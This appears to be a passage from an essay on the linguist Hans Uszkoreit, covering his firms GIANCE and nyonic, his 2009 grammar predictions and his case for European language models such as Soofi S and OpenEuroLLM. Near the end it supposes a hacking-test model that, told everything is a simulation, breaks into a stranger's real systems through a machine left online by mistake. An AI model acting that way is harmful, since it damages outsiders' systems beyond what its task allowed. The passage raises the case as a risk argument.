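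In September 2025 the chief executive, Matt Blumberg, announced that Acrolinx had become Markup AI. The new product scans, scores and rewrites text, including text written by AI. Blumberg (2025), in *Introducing Markup AI*, argued that companies need such a product because generative models cannot reliably check their own output. Slator's *Acrolinx Rebrands as Markup AI, Secures USD 27.5m in Financing* quotes him calling the change "more of a restart than a rebrand", with a new platform, team and location. In a press release, however, Markup AI calls itself a spin-off of Acrolinx, so the company's statements are inconsistent about whether it is the same firm.

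### Yocoy and GIANCE

Uszkoreit co-founded Yocoy, which worked on language software for mobile phones, in Berlin in 2007 and was its chief scientist. Saarland University's publication list includes two 2012 papers on this work. One, by Feiyu Xu, Sven Schmeier and Uszkoreit, is about using mobile technology to overcome communication barriers. The other, by the same three and Renlong Ai, presents YoChina, a mobile dialogue system that works across languages.

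Yocoy probably continued research that began before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Uszkoreit's CV lists papers from 2005 on COMPASS2008, a multilingual mobile guide for tourists that he and Xu both worked on and that included help with restaurants. The company's later history is less clear. His biography from about 2014 still names Yocoy among the firms he co-founded, while his later homepage links to Sematell and Acrolinx but not to Yocoy.

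GIANCE began in Berlin in 2018 and sold automatic monitoring of news and other web sources. Its software searched more than 400 million internet sources for events such as a flood at a supplier's factory or an investigation into a business partner, extracted the facts and sent a short signal to the people concerned. The investor site Zonebourse names Schmeier and Ai as the other founders, which would mean that three of the YoChina paper's four authors started GIANCE.

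The company grew out of a project on supply chains and business information by DFKI, Siemens, the monitoring company Ubermetrics and other partners. The project was probably Smart Data Web, which is listed on DFKI's profile of Uszkoreit and aimed to connect public web information with companies' internal data.

Uszkoreit said that GIANCE's method learned to extract facts from a few examples and improved as it ran. This resembles DARE's approach, which had worked well only where many reports repeated the same facts. A service that reads millions of sources should have more of that repetition. But a minor incident at a small supplier may appear in only one local report, and such incidents are among those customers would most like to hear about early.

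The media monitoring company UNICEPTA bought GIANCE in mid-May 2022 and announced the purchase on 18 May (UNICEPTA, 2022). The company called GIANCE's technology highly precise but gave no test results. The price is not public (Daily Research News Online, *UNICEPTA Buys Data Analyst Giance Technologies*, 2022). GIANCE and Ubermetrics, which UNICEPTA already owned, were to form the group's research and development centre. Uszkoreit joined UNICEPTA's advisory board, and GIANCE's managing director, Philipp Schlenkhoff, took charge of bringing the new products to market. DFKI's profile still describes Uszkoreit as GIANCE's founder and chief scientist and does not mention the sale.

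### Companies he advised

Uszkoreit also held posts at companies that his CV does not list him as founding:

| Company | His role | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Interprice, Berlin | Chief scientist and member of the advisory board | 2000–2001 |
| Interprice, Berlin | Technical advisory board | 2001–2005 |
| GlobalWare (formerly IntraWare), Fulda | Board of directors | 2002–2006 |
| Living-e, Karlsruhe | Scientific advisory board | from 2007 |
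| Lucy Software and Services, Waibstadt | Advisory board | from 2008 |

The CV dates from June 2009, so it does not show when the last two posts ended.

### Beijing: AITC and Lenovo

Uszkoreit's academic work in China began in 2004, when he became co-director of a joint research laboratory for language technology at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He later moved to Beijing. On his personal homepage, he wrote that he lived there most of the time and was co-founder and scientific leader of the Artificial Intelligence Technology Center (AITC) and chief AI adviser to the computer manufacturer Lenovo.

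Despite its name, AITC was a company. Its Chinese name is 北京深知无限人工智能科技有限公司 (Beijing Shenzhi Wuxian Artificial Intelligence Technology Co., Ltd.), and the homepage describes it as a "technology transfer enterprise", a business that brings research into commercial use. The homepage does not describe any products or what he did for Lenovo.

The homepage has no date, but it uses the name Sematell, which the company adopted in February 2016, so Uszkoreit must have edited at least part of the page after that. He led the DFKI lab and its Berlin site until 2017, so he probably moved to Beijing that year or soon after. While there, he kept several research roles in Germany, including one at the Berlin Big Data Center. His current DFKI profile places him in Berlin and mentions neither Beijing post, so both may have ended some time ago.

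### nyonic, 2023–2024

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. For a language model, the first stage usually means learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers can then train the model further or instruct it to answer customers, summarise contracts or extract facts. MailMinder and GIANCE's software each did a narrower job. A foundation model can be the basis for all of these jobs, but the first stage needs a lot of computing power, and few European companies had attempted it.

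In mid-2023 five founders announced nyonic, a Berlin company that would train such models from scratch for European industry. The models were to work in several European languages and comply with European law. The Decoder's *German AI startup Nyonic aims to build generative AI for Europe* gives the founders' roles:

- Vanessa Cann, who was leaving her post as head of the German AI Association, was joint chief executive for the European business.
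- Dong Han, an AI researcher who had founded companies before, was joint chief executive for the global business.
- Johannes Otterbach, who had worked at OpenAI, was in charge of technical development.
- Feiyu Xu, then head of AI at SAP, was to become chief innovation officer in October.
- Uszkoreit was chief scientist.

Xu had written papers with Uszkoreit for about two decades, including those on DARE and Yocoy, and his homepage describes her as his wife and colleague. According to Hahn in *AI Scene grows*, he continued to advise DFKI part-time.

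The team was still collecting and cleaning data and talking to investors when it announced the company. It planned to begin training in the third quarter of 2023 and release a first model in the first quarter of 2024. nyonic had no computing centre of its own, so it rented capacity from commercial providers. Cann told Hahn that she would have preferred infrastructure under European control, and that the shortage of suitable processors showed how much European companies depended on large American cloud providers.

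Cann also said that nyonic would support LEAM, the German AI Association's initiative for European models. Some readers asked online whether the founders' roles in the association created a conflict of interest with their company. Hahn reported that the editors knew of no such conflict.

In February 2024, during the quarter planned for the first release, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Cann, Otterbach, Xu and Uszkoreit were leaving. Of the five founders, only Dong Han remained. *CEO of GenAI startup Nyonic says his cofounders 'trust the company'* (Smith, 2024) cites a company insider who confirmed the departures. The insider said Mars Wang would take over research from Uszkoreit, Alex Li would replace Otterbach, and Carrie Yu would take over communications from Cann.

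Unnamed insiders told *Handelsblatt* that Dong Han had moved away from the plan to build models for European industry and was steering the company towards China. The headline of Smith's article presents this as the reason for the departures, but the article quotes none of the four people who left and does not establish why Uszkoreit did.

Dong Han replied that "nothing has changed about our resolve and focus" on industrial models. He said employees, cofounders, customers and investors trusted the company. His published reply did not address the claim about China, and the company could focus on industrial models while selling them in either market.

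In July 2023, Chinese media reported that nyonic had raised money from Lenovo, which Uszkoreit had advised in Beijing. Smith's account does not include the size or terms of the investment, and nobody had publicly confirmed the funding round by the time the founders left.

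## His public arguments on language models, European dependence and regulation

### Grammar and statistics: the 2009 predictions

In 2009, fourteen years before he helped found a company to train language models, Uszkoreit doubted that software could learn the harder parts of grammar from plain text. Statistical methods dominated research on language processing by then, but their progress had slowed in several areas. *Linguistics in Computational Linguistics* (Uszkoreit, 2009) proposed dividing the work between statistics and hand-written grammar.

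Part of his evidence came from a 2008 comparison of machine translation systems. Statistical systems, which learn from existing translations, generally did best on texts from one subject area for which they had training data, while commercial systems with hand-written rules did best on news about many topics. Statistical systems usually chose better words and were fluent over short stretches, but they dropped verbs and made agreement errors. Rule-based systems usually got the sentence structure right but often chose the wrong word. His group therefore took the structure from a rule-based system and inserted phrases from a statistical one.

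He explained these results by arguing that every grammar has a small set of very complex regularities that occur all the time, and a huge set of simple facts, such as which class a word belongs to. Software could learn the simple facts from text, but linguists would have to write the rules for the complex regularities, or at least understand them well enough to annotate examples. One of his examples was adjectives like "easy". In "Anna is easy to please", someone else pleases Anna, but in "Anna is eager to please", she does the pleasing, although the word order is the same. He wrote that learning this from unannotated text "seems quite impossible", and added that a child cannot learn a language from a radio beside her crib, because she also needs to know what the sentences mean.

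This prediction failed. In *Transformer*, his son Jakob Uszkoreit (2017) reported that the new design had beaten earlier neural networks at translation. Large language models with this design learn most of their grammar by predicting the next word in unannotated text, and they can tell the two sentences about Anna apart without a hand-written rule. Hans Uszkoreit may still be right about children. A language model is trained on far more language than a child ever hears, so the child's limits were a poor guide to the machine's. He had also cautioned that he could not predict how much of a future system people would design and how much it would learn from raw text.

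Another of his 2009 expectations has held up much better. He thought the field should still aim for a reusable model of each language that many applications could share, just as a person uses the same knowledge of a language to speak, read, translate and summarise. He expected this goal to be partly achieved within his lifetime. Foundation models come close to it, though one model usually covers many languages and has no explicitly written grammar.

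### The 2023 talk and LEAM

Uszkoreit gave a talk called "How Universal are Foundation Models?" at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin on 10 May 2023. By then he was emphasising the training data. According to Hahn, in *Rise of AI*, he said that the algorithms were not new and that the new thing was "machine teaching", because the choice of data for the first stage of training already settles the essential questions. He also called foundation models "probability machines, not fact machines", meaning that they produce likely text, which may be false.

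The rest of the talk was about Europe. He showed a chart of the world's foundation models, with a few European models and a single German one, from the company Aleph Alpha, among many American and Chinese ones. Europeans were well represented among the researchers, so he thought it was not too late. But Europe had no company like Google to pay for large models, and he ended with a call to act now and spend public money on supercomputers.

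He also asked for support for LEAM (Large European AI Models), which the German AI Association had started in 2021. Rise of AI's *Agenda* (2023) lists him as a co-initiator of LEAM and a member of its steering board. In January 2023, LEAM presented a feasibility study that Germany's economics ministry had commissioned from the association. The study's central proposal was a German computing centre only for AI, which would cost about €380 million to build and run, according to eco's *Feasibility Study Determines Prerequisites for AI Applications Such as Chatbots in Germany* (2023). The centre's staff would collect data, train open models and help companies adapt them.

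LEAM's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* compares three ways to pay for this. Private investors would have trouble raising the money, since one of the best-known German start-up funds offered only single-digit millions. They would also favour data that promised a profit, so rarer languages would be as poorly served as in existing models. A partnership between state and industry would share the cost but need long negotiations. Public funding had to comply with EU state aid rules. These treat open-source software development as a non-economic activity, so the state could pay for most of the centre as long as its users published their models.

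Uszkoreit had a commercial interest in these proposals, and his organisations stood to gain from the spending he recommended. nyonic, which the founders announced a few weeks after his talk, had to rent its computing power and would have been an obvious user of such a centre. The conference agenda listed his posts at LEAM and UNICEPTA but did not mention nyonic. DFKI and Ubermetrics, which belonged to UNICEPTA, were among the eight organisations that worked on the study with the association. Hahn's editors knew of no conflict of interest in nyonic's case, however, and Uszkoreit's arguments could still be right.

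### The case for European models

His case, as he made it in the 2023 talk and in a February 2025 interview, has four steps:

1. Language models are a basic technology that will change how people live and work.
2. Europe relies on American and Chinese models.
3. Nobody can be sure that American and Chinese politicians will always use the technology for everyone's good.
4. Europe therefore needs models of its own.

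**A basic technology.** Jörg Bienert, then president of the German AI Association, made the same point in his foreword to the LEAM study by comparing language models with Google. Businesses came to depend on its search engine, maps and advertising before anyone had planned for it, and Europe's attempt at a rival search engine failed. The comparison is imperfect because a company can often switch language models but cannot change which search engine its customers use. Many tasks also need only a small model. At the same Berlin conference, Leif-Nissen Lundbæk of the company Xayn described a small search model that, in a test with the broadcaster ZDF, needed 2% of the energy used before. Still, the claim that language models are a basic technology is the least disputed part of the case, and about two-thirds of German AI companies were already working with foundation models in 2023, according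 to eco.

**Reliance on foreign models.** LEAM counted 73% of foundation models as American and 15% as Chinese, according to the business school ESMT Berlin, which left 12% for the rest of the world. These figures measure who makes models. They don't measure dependence, because many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model even if the developer withdraws it. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. A European company that relies on them gives up some quality and depends on foreign developers to keep publishing new ones, but no foreign government can switch off the models it has already downloaded.

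Germany also has a new open model of its own, Soofi S, published in July 2026. The German AI Association coordinated the consortium that developed it, and DFKI was a member. Bienert leads the project and also runs LEAM's company, according to Rise of AI's *Jörg Bienert*, so Soofi is in effect LEAM's successor, although Uszkoreit is not among its listed authors. The economics ministry gave the project €20 million, about a twentieth of what LEAM had wanted for its centre. heise online's *Soofi* reported at the launch that the original goal was a model with 100 billion parameters. Soofi S has 31.6 billion and uses about a tenth of them for each word or piece of a word.

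*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) compared Soofi S with 15 other open models. Soofi S had the highest English and German scores among the models whose developers had published data and code as well as weights. It roughly matched foreign open models of 14 to 27 billion parameters that use all their parameters at every step. The comparison did not include the leading closed models.

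Soofi S also shows that a European model can still depend on foreign technology. The team copied its design unchanged from Nemotron 3 Nano, a model by the American chip maker NVIDIA, and trained the model on up to 512 NVIDIA chips in a Deutsche Telekom computing centre in Munich. Copying the design carries little risk, because NVIDIA has published it and cannot take it back. Relying on the chips is riskier, since Europe would need new ones for every larger model and the American government can restrict their export. Droste and colleagues call the model sovereign because it was trained in Germany under European rules, a narrower sense than independence from American suppliers.

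Uszkoreit gave distrust of foreign governments as a reason for Europe to have its own language models. In Table.Media's *DeepSeek* (2025), an interview with him and Feiyu Xu, he asked whether Europeans would trust American or Chinese politicians to use a potentially harmful technology for all humanity if Europe no longer controlled it. He was doubtful. The same doubt could apply to European politicians, and owning a model does not stop another government from misusing its own. A European model would protect Europe from more limited dangers, such as a foreign government cutting off access to a service, reading the data that users send to it, or influencing its answers.

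Open weights deal with the first two of these dangers but only partly with the third. Uszkoreit mentioned that DeepSeek's model sometimes refused to answer politically sensitive questions, and said that experts would spend weeks and months testing it for hidden traps. A downloaded copy keeps the behaviour its developers trained into it. Users can train it further to remove the problems they notice, but they may miss a trap that appears only in rare situations.

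Europe could avoid relying on foreign services without training every model from scratch. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for all 24 official EU languages, which Slator reports was built on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Adapting an existing model costs much less than training a new one, but it gives less control over the result. The original developer has already chosen most of the training data, and Uszkoreit says those choices matter most. His argument is strongest where no suitable open model exists, and META-NET's ratings had shown years earlier that private companies neglect smaller languages.

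### DeepSeek, chips and elite centres

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Uszkoreit in January 2025 with a model that was nearly as good as the best American ones and apparently much cheaper to train. He told Table.Media that he had checked the figures that day with his former team in China. He said some of the numbers might be "tweaked", but the efficiency was impressive. He credited a very effective compression method in the first stage of training, and later training that progressed from simple tasks to complicated ones. He considered most of the rest a combination of known techniques.

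Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and NVIDIA's share price fell. Uszkoreit thought they had overreacted. He said developers were training on about 14 trillion words and had hardly touched technical literature, feature films or the images that self-driving cars collect. If training became cheaper, they would do more of it. The training of Soofi S fits this prediction, since its makers used about 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) only a year later. But cheaper training helps a country that is content to stay somewhat behind. The main Soofi S run took seven weeks and about 253,000 chip-hours. At an assumed four dollars an hour, that is roughly a million dollars, though the salaries, experiments and failed attempts behind a model usually cost far more than the final run.

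He blamed Germany's weak position partly on how it distributes research money. The federal government was funding some 20 AI competence centres, service centres and laboratories. He said each had just enough money to publish respected papers, and none could build a really large system. He would have preferred one to three elite centres, but expected the federal states that received nothing to block the plan.

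The complaint is reasonable, because a large training run does need many chips in one place. But if the government backs three centres and they choose the wrong approach, nobody else has the means to try another. DFKI would also have been an obvious candidate for the money. And DeepSeek is an odd model for a state programme of elite centres, since it was a private company that, as Uszkoreit pointed out, had hired young people with good ideas instead of looking for the most experienced engineers.

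In the same interview, Xu drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, saying that not everything had to be organised by the state and that entrepreneurs should play a key role. She was also more optimistic than Uszkoreit about Europe's position, because anyone could build on published research and open models. She also pointed out that users could download DeepSeek's model and run it without sending their questions to China.

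### OpenEuroLLM

Uszkoreit preferred a European strategy to a German one. He saw a "glimmer of hope" in OpenEuroLLM, a project that began that month to develop open models for Europe's languages. The project had access to public supercomputers, including one in Barcelona. He complained that it had taken far too long to convince the people who had to approve it.

His enthusiasm for OpenEuroLLM is somewhat at odds with his views on German funding. The project has 20 partners, which Slator's *OpenEuroLLM, an ‘Open, Compliant, Diverse’ Series of Foundation Models* lists as 11 universities, five companies and four computing centres. They are working towards shared models, while the German centres he criticised worked separately, but a consortium of that size is far from the concentration he had called for earlier in the interview. One of its two leaders, AMD Silo AI, belongs to an American chip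 maker.

After a year, OpenEuroLLM was still short of computing power, even though it had secured time on four large European supercomputers. In *First year progress and next steps* (2026), its coordinator, Jan Hajič, called the shortage a significant challenge for the final models. This supports what Uszkoreit had said about chips.

The first official model, Prelude 9B, appeared on 2 December 2026, 22 months after the start. It has about nine billion parameters, and the partners trained it on around ten trillion tokens using 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. They published the weights, code, training logs and most of the data, but the data for the last phase was still missing, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). Outside researchers can therefore examine how the model developed, which is impossible with most commercial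 models.

Prelude is only a first step toward replacing foreign models. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, it ranked among the strongest open models the project tested on multilingual tasks. But it can only continue a text, and OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot until it has been trained to follow instructions and safety measures have been added. The project planned a version with further training within weeks. Prelude's design closely follows Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

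The training data is also less European than the project's purpose suggests. English, mathematics and computer code make up 80% of it. The other 34 languages share about two trillion tokens, an average of about 60 billion each, and the small ones presumably get much less. The makers say the model works best in languages with plenty of text. Public money has produced an open model that covers small languages, as Uszkoreit hoped, but those languages are still short of text.

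### Regulation and harm without malice

Uszkoreit has spoken less about the risks of AI itself. In July 2023 the journalist Frank Sieren published a two-part interview with him about Europe's chances against China and the weaknesses of ChatGPT. The first part is titled *The magic potion works*. According to a headline from that month, Uszkoreit was "more concerned about excessive regulation than evil AI systems". The interview is behind a paywall, and his reasons are not publicly known.

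While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Bienert, one of the people Uszkoreit worked with, objected at the Berlin conference to strict duties for general-purpose models whatever their use. He compared this to making a screw manufacturer meet the same standard for a shelf as for an aircraft wing, and said small companies and open-source projects would suffer most. Uszkoreit may have agreed, but no known statement of his confirms it. The comparison is also incomplete. Although a screw maker cannot know where each screw will end up, the developer of a general-purpose model is often the only one who can find and correct a fault that every product built on the model will share.

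The headline presents a choice between regulation and "evil" systems, which also leaves out the more ordinary danger that a system does harm without ill will. Uszkoreit's phrase about probability machines already describes a mild form of this danger, since a model can give false medical advice simply because the words are likely.

In a more serious case, a company might test whether a model can break into computers and tell it that everything it meets is a simulation. If someone has left the test machine connected to the internet by mistake, the model could break into a stranger's real systems with no hostile aim, just by carrying out its task. The stranger would suffer the same damage as in a deliberate attack.

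The hypothetical case suggests that the absence of evil systems is a poor reason to worry less about AI than about regulation. It cannot prove that the AI Act is well designed, or that any particular rule would prevent such an accident. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Until those duties apply, nobody can measure what they cost European developers or how much harm they prevent.
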